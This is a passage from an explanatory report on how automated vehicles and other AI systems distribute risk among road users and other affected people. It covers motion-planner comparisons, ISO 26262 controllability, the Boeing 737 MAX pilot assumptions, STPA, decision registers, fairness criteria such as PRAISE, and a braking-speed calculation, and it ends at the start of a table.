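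The researchers compared this "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the car's highest risks were about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but those of pedestrians and cyclists were much lower. They used equal weights and presented their results as graphs. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the comparison with weights from a survey (0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst harm) and published the numbers. The table gives the total harm in the simulated collisions, with each person's harm measured from 0 to 1. The column for other vehicles is his figure for all other road users minus those for pedestrians and cyclists.

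| Planner | The automated car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% but total harm by only 2%. Harm to the automated car rose by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, but more of it shifted to people in other vehicles. Their harm, calculated by subtraction, rose by 1.07, about twice the car's increase of 0.51, and they had no say in which planner the car used.

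The last row shows why it is risky to judge a planner by its principles. The planner that minimises the worst possible harm is meant to protect whoever could be hurt most, but in the simulations it hurt pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did, probably because it ignores how likely each harm is.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because there were few collisions and the simulated traffic followed a fixed script without reacting to the car. Geisslinger found that the planners' paths differed so little that an observer could hardly tell them apart in a single scenario, so a test driver following such a car would probably not notice which weights it used. In a few scenarios, however, the principles led to paths that were on average more than 10 metres apart two seconds ahead. An evaluator who knows the weights can search for those scenarios and test them.

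The simulations left out the discount for responsibility, so it needs separate attention. It gives less weight to the safety of someone who breaks a traffic rule, such as a pedestrian who crosses where it is illegal. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100%, and they also apply a small one to heavy vehicles, however well they are driven. Even so, a company that adopted this term would give jaywalkers less protection, mostly without their knowledge.

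*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that Geisslinger and colleagues estimated risk only from the automated car's point of view. That estimate misses the danger to a driver who has the car in a blind spot. In 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving, the study compared an "egoistic" planner with an "altruistic" one that considers only other people's risk and a "collective" one that averages the two. It also varied how well other road users could predict the car's movements. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by about 8%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective one let it pass.

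The altruistic planner produced the highest overall risk of the three. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. Here too, other road users did not react to the car, which may exaggerate the conflict between their safety and the car's.

Designing a car to protect other people can also make its passengers safer. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained driving software by trial and error on about 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company, and tested it on 75 others. Under their strictest limit on risk, the version trained to consider everyone's risk had lower scores than the version trained to consider only its own car's, both for risk to others (0.071 against 0.099) and for risk to its own car (0.029 against 0.041). Under the loosest limit, the risk to its own car was slightly higher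 (0.031 against 0.025). The results varied widely between scenarios.

When software learns to drive instead of following a formula, engineers influence the trade-off between different people's risks through the rewards they set, not directly. Li and Okhrin, for example, deducted 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. An evaluator needs these numbers in the design record, along with the measured risk to each group, because the rewards do not guarantee the result. When Li and Okhrin removed the part of the software that remembers recent events, the "ethical" version imposed more risk on others than the "selfish" one under the strictest limit (0.213 against 0.158).

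### Who must act when the system fails

Engineers decide early who will deal with a failure. Graubohm and Maurer observe that developers choose their fallback strategies while writing the first requirements, and that makers of driver-assistance systems have mostly relied on the driver. Car safety engineers include this reliance in their calculations as controllability, the assumed ability of a driver or other person to avoid harm once a hazard arises.

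ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** describes how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. The top rating, E4, covers situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time.
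- **Controllability** runs from C0, where people can generally cope, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid the harm.

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Higher levels require more thorough design, testing and protection against faults. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, S3 and E4, the level depends entirely on how well engineers assume people can avoid the harm.

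| Share of people who can avoid the harm | Controllability | Required level | Target share of hardware failures that must not cause the hazard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90% | C3 | D | 99% |
| At least 90% | C2 | C | 97% |
| At least 99% | C1 | B | 90% |

Suppose a lane-keeping system could steer a car towards oncoming traffic. At first, the engineers assume that most drivers could not correct it in time, which requires level D. Then a trial with alert volunteers finds that 95% can, and the requirement drops to C. If the engineers argue that real customers will do even better, it drops to B. The steering system is as dangerous as before, but the engineers now rely on drivers for protection that the hardware would have had to provide, and the share of hardware failures allowed to cause the hazard on their own has risen from 1% to 10%.

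This is often reasonable. Drivers can correct a gentle pull on the wheel, and making every part to level D would waste money that could prevent other accidents. But it is dangerous to apply figures from alert drivers to people whom the automation has encouraged to stop paying attention. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) argues that engineers need to re-examine controllability for cars in which a person and a machine share control, because greater automation weakens human control as a main defence against hazards.

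An average also doesn't show which drivers cannot cope. If 95% of drivers can correct the steering, the other 5% may include a disproportionate number of old, tired or inexperienced drivers, and people in the oncoming lane share their risk. In a car with no driver, a favourable controllability rating has to depend on other people's reactions, such as a pedestrian jumping clear or a driver behind braking in time. An evaluator should find out whose reactions each rating depends on, and whether those people know it.

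### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Aircraft makers use different categories from carmakers, but they too base safety requirements partly on what they expect people to do. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when those expectations are wrong.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, and a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the tail's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed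 high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions behind Boeing's assessment of what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not:

1. Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
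3. Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
4. Pilots would follow the emergency steps they had memorised in training.

With these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The "major" category covers failures that reduce control or safety margins or add to the crew's workload. The classification determined how strict the requirements would be for equipment, procedures and training. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to lower speeds and reassessed it in a simulator in 2016, but kept the same classification.

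In simulator tests, Boeing's engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it and observed how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The tests therefore left out the hardest part for an airline crew, which would be dealing with several confusing problems at once.

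On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it repeatedly until the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, but after several nose-down movements they switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely.

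The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, responded in November with an emergency change to the flight manual that described the fault in more detail and told pilots to use those cut-off switches. Preventing another crash still depended on the pilots while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had the same kind of sensor fault. Flight data suggest that its crew used the switches, but the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Half a minute before impact, the electric control was apparently on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

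Boeing followed FAA guidance that allowed its assumptions about how pilots would respond. But the NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. One crew landed safely, but even they did not recognise the problem at once. Without any way of knowing it, the passengers bore the risk that their pilots would not respond as Boeing expected.

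The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the relevant 737 MAX assessments to account for all the alerts pilots might face, and to change the design, procedures or training wherever it could be dangerous for pilots to respond differently than assumed. It recommended the same for every other type of airliner certified in the United States, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also called for proper methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. Finally, it recommended setting standards for cockpit tools that show pilots what to deal with first, and requiring airliners to carry those tools. Four years later, GAMA (2023), a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, published recommendations on twelve topics, two of which were assumptions about crews and pilots' response times.

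### Searching the design

Some decisions about risk are easy to find because they are expressed as numbers, like a braking threshold. Others are implicit in the design, like the expectation that a pilot will ignore a shaking control column and focus on the tail. Hazard analysis, the structured search for ways a system could cause harm, can reveal these implicit decisions.

Conventional methods concentrate on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures and events that could cause it. Both methods suit parts such as wires and valves, whose failure rates engineers often know. They are weaker when each part works as its designers intended but the combination is dangerous. In the 737 MAX, a sensor failed, but MCAS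 then responded to the high reading as Boeing had designed it to.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) concentrates on control. It treats software, operators, managers and regulators alike as controllers, each of which gives instructions and receives information. The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back.
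3. For each instruction, they consider how it could be unsafe: if it is missing, if someone gives it when they should not, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. They work out why a controller might do this, including what it might wrongly believe.

For a robotaxi service, the third and fourth steps might produce entries like these.

| Controller | Unsafe action | People endangered | Decision behind it |
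|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brakes too late for a person it has not recognised | Pedestrians | Detection threshold |
| Remote assistant | Tells the car to proceed while a child is out of the cameras' view | Pedestrians, especially small children | Position of the cameras |
| Operations manager | Gives each assistant so many cars that a stopped car waits for help | Passengers, people behind, patients waiting for an ambulance | Number of cars per assistant |
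| Release manager | Approves an update before testers have tried it in a new district | Everyone on that district's roads | Release criteria |

A parts-based analysis would probably miss the cases in the last two rows, because no part of the car has failed in either. Monkhouse adapted STPA for cars that share control with a driver and tried it on several driver-assistance and automated systems. She also tested it with engineers at the self-driving company Oxbotica. She describes the method as a proof of concept that still needs testing in real product development.

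STPA does not produce probabilities, so evaluators cannot use it to tell whether an unsafe action will happen once a week or once a century. It makes sense to use it to find the dangerous interactions, and to use conventional methods to estimate how often their physical causes will occur. Neither approach requires analysts to say which people each hazard endangers, so they need to add a column for this to the analysis.

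Larwood and colleagues propose an even earlier check, which engineers can make before building anything. The engineers draw the steps that the person and the machine each take to observe a situation, make sense of it, decide and act. Wherever information passes between the two, they consider what could go wrong. They check whether the machine's output could be inaccurate, biased, inconsistent, oversensitive to small changes, unclear about its confidence or unreliable near the edge of the ODD. They also consider whether people might use the output in ways the designers did not intend, or stop using it. Finally, they trace the causes and effects of each problem.

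One example is an imaginary AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land and the recommendation is too complicated for a busy controller to understand in time, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Tracing the problem back suggests two possible causes: unusual data near the edge of the system's operating range, and a recommendation that keeps changing in response to small changes in the traffic. The method has been shown only on an invented case, so there is no evidence yet that it catches more problems than a good engineering review. But it requires few resources, and applying it to MCAS would have directed attention to what the pilots would see, hear and feel when a sensor failed.

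### The decision register

These searches produce a list of decisions, which the developer should keep in a decision register. Each entry needs to record the choice, the alternatives the developer rejected, the assumption behind the choice, the groups of people it affects, the person who approved it, and the evidence that would reopen it. Here are two imaginary entries for a robotaxi.

| | Braking threshold | Remote assistance |
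|---|---|---|
| Choice | The sensitive setting | One assistant for every 20 cars |
| Alternatives rejected | The less sensitive setting; an extra sensor | One assistant for every 10 cars |
| Assumption | 0.2% of false hard brakings injure an occupant | Assistants answer 99% of calls within 10 seconds |
| Groups affected | Less risk for pedestrians; more for passengers and people in cars behind | More risk for passengers, people behind a stopped car and patients waiting for an ambulance |
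| Approved by | The head of vehicle safety, by name, with the date | The head of operations, by name, with the date |
| Reopen if | More than 0.3% of false hard brakings injure an occupant | More than 1% of calls in any month wait longer than 10 seconds |

The assumption and the evidence that would reopen it should be specific enough to test. "Pilots will respond appropriately" is too vague, but a simulator trial could refute "Nine crews out of ten, facing every alert that a failed sensor sets off, will use the cut-off switches within 10 seconds". The approver should be an individual, because a committee's name rarely tells an evaluator whom to question. The fairness of the resulting distribution of risk is a separate judgement, but it is hard to make without knowing which groups gain and lose.

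A register of design choices could easily grow too long to read. The best way to keep it short is to include only those that noticeably change some group's risk. Engineers can find these by varying one setting at a time in simulation and recording the harm to each group, much as Geisslinger did with the planner weights. They can leave out a setting that changes nobody's risk across a wide range of scenarios, though two settings may change risk together even if neither does alone.

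The same experiment exposes decisions missing from the register. If changing a number in the software doubles the risk to cyclists and the register has no entry for that number, somebody made an important choice without recording it, or perhaps without noticing it. This check works even if the company's paperwork is poor, as long as the evaluator can run the software and the simulation represents cyclists reasonably well.

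An evaluator can find other omissions by comparing documents. Every line in a hazard analysis that relies on a driver, pilot or remote assistant acting correctly should have a matching entry with evidence for that assumption. Every safety feature the developer has switched off and every task it has taken away from a person should also have an entry. Uber would have needed one entry for its braking delay in Tempe and another for disabling Volvo's emergency braking.

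If an entry in the register lists no rejected alternatives, the developer may have carried the choice over from an older product without reconsidering it. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots when it assessed flight controls on all its models, so the assumptions were older than MCAS. The designers may never have considered a group that appears in no entry, such as wheelchair users or people in following cars. If all the approval dates fall in the week before an inspection, the developer probably wrote the register for the inspector. Records dated automatically by the engineering software are harder to fake.

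An engineer may have thought hard about a choice and written nothing down, so a missing entry doesn't prove the choice was bad. The evaluator can interview the people involved, look through old test reports and ask the developer to complete the entry. Until someone produces evidence for the assumption, the evaluator should treat it as untested and work out who would be hurt if it were false.

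## Judging whether the distribution of risk is acceptable

A decision register records who gains and who loses from a design choice, but someone still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. The two braking thresholds from the previous section can illustrate this decision if we add a baseline for comparison. Suppose human drivers on the same roads injure 25 occupants and 20 pedestrians per 100 million kilometres.

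| Injuries per 100 million km | Human drivers | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 25 | 20 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 10 | 26 |
| Total | 45 | 30 | 28 |

Both settings injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The less sensitive one has the lower total, but it injures six more pedestrians than human drivers do. There are at least five ways to judge such a choice, and they don't all give the same answer.

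### The lowest total

The simplest approach is to minimise total risk, which means choosing the less sensitive setting. An injury matters equally whoever suffers it, so 28 injuries seems better than 30. Most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, and anyone who divides their time between the two roles in the same proportion as the whole population is safest when the total is lowest.

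The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 experts set up by Germany's transport minister, accepted part of this argument. It held that governments should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. It also held that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. It reasoned that vaccination is therefore in the interest even of the people it later harms.

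The less sensitive setting fails this condition because it cuts occupants' risk by 92% but raises pedestrians' risk by 30%. Someone who walks everywhere and cannot afford a robotaxi faces more risk and gets none of the benefit. Read literally, the condition also rules out the sensitive setting, which cuts occupants' risk by 20% and pedestrians' risk by 50%. But the vaccination argument only requires everyone's risk to fall, even if the percentages differ.

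### No group worse off than before

An expert group advising the European Commission went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), recommending that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The group added that cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for extra injuries, because people's safety should not be traded for other social goods. Of the two settings, only the sensitive one passes this test.

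The rule applies separately to every new model and software update. Suppose 90% of a company's cars use the sensitive setting and 10% use the less sensitive one. The fleet injures an average of 11.6 pedestrians per 100 million kilometres, well below the figure of 20 for human drivers, but the cars with the less sensitive setting still fail the rule.

A strict version of this rule can block large improvements. A car that injured one occupant and 21 pedestrians would fail the rule even though it would prevent more than half of the 45 injuries. A company could often, but not always, solve this by lowering the car's speed or keeping it off the busiest streets. Here, following the rule adds only two injuries in total, and even that difference depends on the share of false brakings that hurt someone, which is uncertain.

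The rule also needs a fair baseline. Bonnefon and colleagues warn against comparing automated cars tested in good weather with people who drive in all weathers, or new cars with old ones that lack modern safety equipment. Even with the right baseline, a car that fails the rule can appear to pass by chance. For example, a car that injures 26 pedestrians per 100 million kilometres in the long run has about a one-in-seven chance of injuring 20 or fewer in its first 100 million.

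### Priority for the least protected

Leaving nobody worse off preserves whatever unfairness already exists on the roads. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore also suggest using automated vehicles to reduce it. Researchers would compare each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours but 20% of the deaths, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their cars will bring that ratio down, perhaps by slowing near cyclists and giving them more room. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow this only if the car can reliably detect the people concerned and the total harm to other road users does not rise above its present level.

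The sensitive setting stays within the second limit, since it results in 20 occupant injuries, compared with 25 at present. It is also preferable even if pedestrians are given only slight priority, since by the previous section's calculation a pedestrian injury need only count for more than 1.125 occupant injuries.

The expert group argues that this corrects an inequality that human drivers helped to create, in reply to the objection that it values some people's lives above others'. The German commission strictly prohibited distinctions by age, gender or physical condition in unavoidable accidents, whereas the European group suggests extra caution around children and wheelchair users. These positions are compatible because a car that slows down near a school is reducing the risk of an accident, not choosing whom to hit in one. The German commission itself wanted cars to drive defensively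 and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable people.

### A limit on any one person's risk

Group averages can hide much higher risks to some individuals. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year in a city with 500,000 pedestrians, and a quarter of the injured pedestrians come from the 5,000 people who live around the busiest pick-up point. With the less sensitive setting, the average pedestrian's yearly risk of injury is about 1 in 19,000, but for those residents it is 1 in 770. The sensitive setting reduces their risk to 1 in 2,000. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on any individual's yearly risk would rule out the less sensitive setting.

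The argument for a limit is that small benefits to any number of people do not justify putting one person in extreme danger. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long applied this idea to industrial hazards, and its guideline treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public. The German commission gave no number, but held that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Geisslinger's motion planner sets a maximum risk for each path the car considers. This protects people less than a yearly limit does, because the risks from many acceptable paths past the same home can add up to an unacceptable yearly risk.

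### Terms nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed judging arrangements by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, assuming that everyone is looking for terms that others could accept too. The rejection has to be reasonable because anyone can object to anything. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) adopt this test as their definition of an ethically acceptable system in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*.

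With the less sensitive setting, pedestrians can complain that they are in more danger than before, get no ride in return and had no choice, when another setting would have made everyone safer. With the sensitive setting, passengers can complain about 18 injuries that the less sensitive one would have prevented. But they are still safer than with a human driver, they get the ride, and they can refuse it, so the pedestrians have the stronger complaint. Comparing complaints in this way takes account of benefits, choices and alternatives that injury counts leave out, though it relies more on judgement.

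Only the criterion of lowest total risk therefore favours the less sensitive setting. A sensible procedure is to discard any option that leaves a group worse off or puts an individual in extreme danger, then compare the total risk of the remaining options, giving some extra weight to risks to the least protected people.

### The PRAISE pattern

Porter and colleagues turned their definition into a template for an argument, which they call PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance. It works much like a safety case, except that the claim at the top is that using the system will be ethically acceptable. The argument builds up to that claim in seven steps:

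1. The team describes the system, its purpose and the place where it will operate.
2. It lists the benefits to each affected group in a matrix, with evidence of how likely and how important they are.
3. It lists each group's residual risks in a second matrix, with their likelihood and severity. These include stress, loss of privacy and loss of work as well as injury.
4. It lists constraints on autonomy in a third matrix, for the people closest to the system. The team considers whether the system manipulates or misleads them, whether it acts on considerations they would endorse, and whether they can give informed consent and stop it. For example, a lone passenger at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
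5. It looks for unfair combinations of roles, an idea taken from Hansson. No group may bear only risk, any group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained.
6. It checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities, for instance because disabled people cannot use it.
7. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the three matrices together. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and the practical facts, and propose changes until everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium.

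Porter and colleagues assume that nobody should deploy the system if the team cannot remove the unfair combinations in the fifth step by changing the system or its surroundings. Throughout, the team must make its evidence and design decisions visible enough for others to check.

Here is a small combined matrix for an imaginary robotaxi service that uses the sensitive setting. The injury figures are per 100 million kilometres.

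| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenient travel; fewer injuries than with human drivers | 20 injuries; cameras record them in the car | Can refuse the ride but cannot choose the braking setting |
| Pedestrians | Half as many injuries as human drivers cause | 10 injuries; cameras film them in the street | Cannot opt out |
| Remote staff | Wages; no exposure to traffic | Stress; blame for crashes they had little time to prevent | No say in how many cars they supervise |
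| Other drivers | Possibly fewer collisions | Hitting a robotaxi that brakes for nothing; lost work for taxi drivers | Cannot opt out |
| Company | Fares and driving data | Lawsuits, losses and a damaged reputation | Not applicable |

The row for other drivers is the weakest, because their benefit is only possible and nobody has measured their risk. For the fifth step to succeed, the company has to find evidence that they benefit, reduce false braking or offer compensation. Taxi drivers who lose their jobs might receive retraining, which is one of the adjustments Porter and colleagues suggest.

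With the less sensitive setting, pedestrians no longer benefit and instead suffer six extra injuries. The company might then point to cleaner air or offer local people free rides. PRAISE leaves room to argue that these benefits make up for the injuries, but the European group's rule does not. For physical injuries, the European rule is better. Free rides would be spread over the whole neighbourhood, but the injuries would fall on a few people, and a company that can compensate people for extra danger has less reason to remove it.

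### A trial on a healthcare voice agent

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried PRAISE on Dora, an automated voice agent that calls patients after cataract surgery and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve British hospital trusts had commissioned Dora. The researchers, half of whom worked for Dora's developer, Ufonia, went through the argument in four workshops.

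Good evidence supported the benefits to patients. In one review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Waiting times for follow-up had also fallen from six weeks towards a target of three or four weeks, which might help even patients who could not use Dora.

It was less clear whether Dora would benefit frontline clinicians. The team had expected it to relieve them of repetitive work, but realised it might also leave them with only the hard cases, which could exhaust them sooner. Trainees might lose the chance to practise on routine calls. Hospitals decided whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians had little say, yet they could be blamed for its mistakes. The workshops also identified patients who might receive worse care, including non-native English speakers and people uncomfortable on the telephone. The proposed changes included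 the option of a human caller, a number to ring with concerns, and clearer rules about who is responsible for what.

A test of Dora's medical accuracy would have missed most of these useful findings. But the results are interim, and some members of the team helped to make the product they were assessing. The team had not yet brought in patient representatives or a wider group of frontline clinicians, and it did not compare PRAISE with another method. It found no clearly unfair combination of roles, but it assumed that the limits on clinicians' and patients' autonomy were not "undue", a question it left open. Kaas and colleagues also acknowledge that no common scale exists for comparing a health benefit with a loss of professional skill.

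### The competent and careful driver

Regulators mostly use a simpler benchmark. The UN rules of June 2026, for example, require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than matching average human driving, which includes driving while tired or drunk, but it does not specify who should benefit from the extra safety.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that wrote the rules. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the benchmark as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver or with a set of behaviours expected of careful drivers, and the text does not rank the two approaches.

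Whether a system passes can depend on whether the manufacturer compares total injuries or injuries in each group. Suppose a competent and careful driver injures a fifth fewer people than the drivers in the baseline, so that 20 occupants and 16 pedestrians are injured, or 36 people in total. Both settings pass if the manufacturer compares totals. If it compares each group separately, the sensitive setting just passes, but the less sensitive one fails because it injures ten more pedestrians than the benchmark allows. The benchmark therefore limits how risk is distributed only if it is applied to each group separately.

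Comparing a vehicle's behaviour with a careful driver's could also protect pedestrians, since a careful driver slows down for someone half-hidden at the kerb. The UK government is taking this approach. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), it consulted on draft principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles to authorise. Its announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, lists five themes: control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

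However, it matters which situations the comparison includes. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out that UNECE's models of careful drivers cover events such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking, where a good response helps everyone, but not conflicts of interest. In their example of such a conflict, an automated car comes up behind a slower cyclist. Its passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its speed, but overtaking would mean crossing a solid double line. A car could outperform the reference driver whenever another car cuts in and still pass cyclists too closely. An evaluator should therefore get the manufacturer's results for each group and look for test scenarios in which protecting one person disadvantages another.

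### Vague principles and convenient groups

Luke Munn, a critic of AI ethics, argues that ethical principles are meaningless because nobody defines them, isolated from engineering practice, and toothless because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that their template defines its terms, has a set place for trade-offs and could become part of regulatory approval. This answers only part of the criticism, because "undue" and "reasonably" still leave a determined company plenty of room for interpretation, as the Dora workshops found with "undue". Official guidance is not much more developed. The University of York's page on justifying trade-offs between risks and benefits still lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

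Numerical rules are harder to evade than vaguer tests. If a company has promised to leave no group worse off and the harms to one group rise from 20 to 26, it cannot argue that it kept its promise. Vaguer tests are more useful for harms that nobody can count well, such as a remote assistant's stress.

Even a numerical rule depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Suppose human drivers also injure 15 cyclists per 100 million kilometres and the less sensitive setting injures eight. A company that combines pedestrians and cyclists as "people outside cars" can report a fall from 35 injuries to 34, which hides a 30% rise for pedestrians. A critic can keep dividing the groups until one of them looks worse off. Even if a car were exactly as safe as human drivers for everybody, about half of a long list of small groups would look worse off by chance.

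The best protection is for the evaluator to fix the groups before seeing any results, based on how the system could hurt people. Bonnefon and colleagues mention several groups that a designer could easily overlook: children, whose movements are hard to predict; wheelchair users; blind people, who may not hear an electric car; and people in a crowd, where one person can hide another. A small group may never have enough injuries for a useful count, so the evaluator may have to measure how reliably the car detects its members instead.

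The outer boundary of an assessment is harder to set. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should include the miners who extract the metals, the workers who label the training images, or future generations. They warn that a narrow scope is convenient but can become deliberate blindness. An evaluation of a braking threshold can leave out miners because the threshold hardly affects them, but there is less reason to leave them out when evaluating a whole robotaxi service.

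### Who has the authority to decide

Knowing how a threshold works gives engineers no special right to decide how much danger pedestrians should accept for passengers' sake. The German commission made public authorities responsible for licensing and monitoring automated driving, and wanted guidance on programming the cars to be public and reviewed by an independent body. But expert panels have limits too. The commission's members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of a motorists' club, but nobody from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

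Engineers still have to set the threshold, usually before any authority gives them a rule. If they leave fairness to others, in practice they accept whatever distribution the software produces. Their proper role is to work out the results for each group, present the realistic alternatives and pass the decision to a named person who is accountable for it. A regulator can then overrule that person, which is impossible if nobody knows that a choice was made.

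Consultation lets the people exposed to the risk help judge whether its distribution is acceptable. They often know things that the designers don't, such as where children cut across a road or which crossing a blind resident uses every morning. They can point out harms missing from the matrices and explain which changes would make the risk acceptable to them. In Dora's case, clinicians could have told the team whether routine calls are a burden or a welcome break. The British government has commissioned research of this kind. BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, notes that the Department for Transport published a study of how the public understands safety and "careful and competent" driving.

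People cannot tell a company how often its sensors will miss a pedestrian, though, and their answers may depend on figures the company supplies. The people who attend a meeting also cannot consent for the visitors, children and night workers who don't. Porter and colleagues accept that trustworthy regulators may sometimes have to consent on people's behalf. Majority support does not show that the distribution of risk is acceptable either. In a district where most people ride in robotaxis and few walk, residents might well vote for the less sensitive setting, but the pedestrians' objection would be just as reasonable as before.

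The loudest and richest participants can dominate a consultation. To prevent this, Porter and colleagues recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on terms that everyone could accept. An evaluator can check afterwards what the consultation changed. If the company held it after finalizing the design and changed nothing, it probably did so mainly to get approval.

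## Checking data, simulation and release decisions during development

A company can choose a fair distribution of risk and then unintentionally undo it during development. For example, designers may choose a sensitive braking setting to protect pedestrians, but engineers may then train the detector on images that include few children, or someone may raise the threshold because test drivers complain about false alarms. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the finished system still protects the people the designers meant it to protect.

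### Following one requirement

Take a robotaxi that works at night on streets lined with parked cars. Its hazard analysis includes the danger that a child runs out from behind one of them and the robotaxi does not stop in time. Engineers first need to know how fast it must react. Suppose the child comes into view *t* seconds before reaching the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi travels at speed *v*, starts braking after a delay *r* and slows at a rate *a*. In the hardest case, the two would arrive at the same moment, so the robotaxi is *vt* metres away when the child appears. It can stop short if

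$$vr + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vt, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le 2a(t - r)$$

Suppose the robotaxi starts braking at 7 m/s² 0.3 seconds after a child appears 1.5 metres from its path. A child running at 3 m/s reaches the path in half a second, so the robotaxi can go no faster than 2.8 m/s, or about 6 mph, if it is to avoid hitting the child. If it keeps another 1.5 metres away from the parked cars, the child takes a full second and the robotaxi can go 22 mph. The requirement therefore applies to the motion planner as well as the detector. If the company chooses the wider gap and a limit of 20 mph, the detector must recognise the child within 0.3 seconds, or three images from a camera that takes ten a second.

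| Step | What engineers do about the child | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
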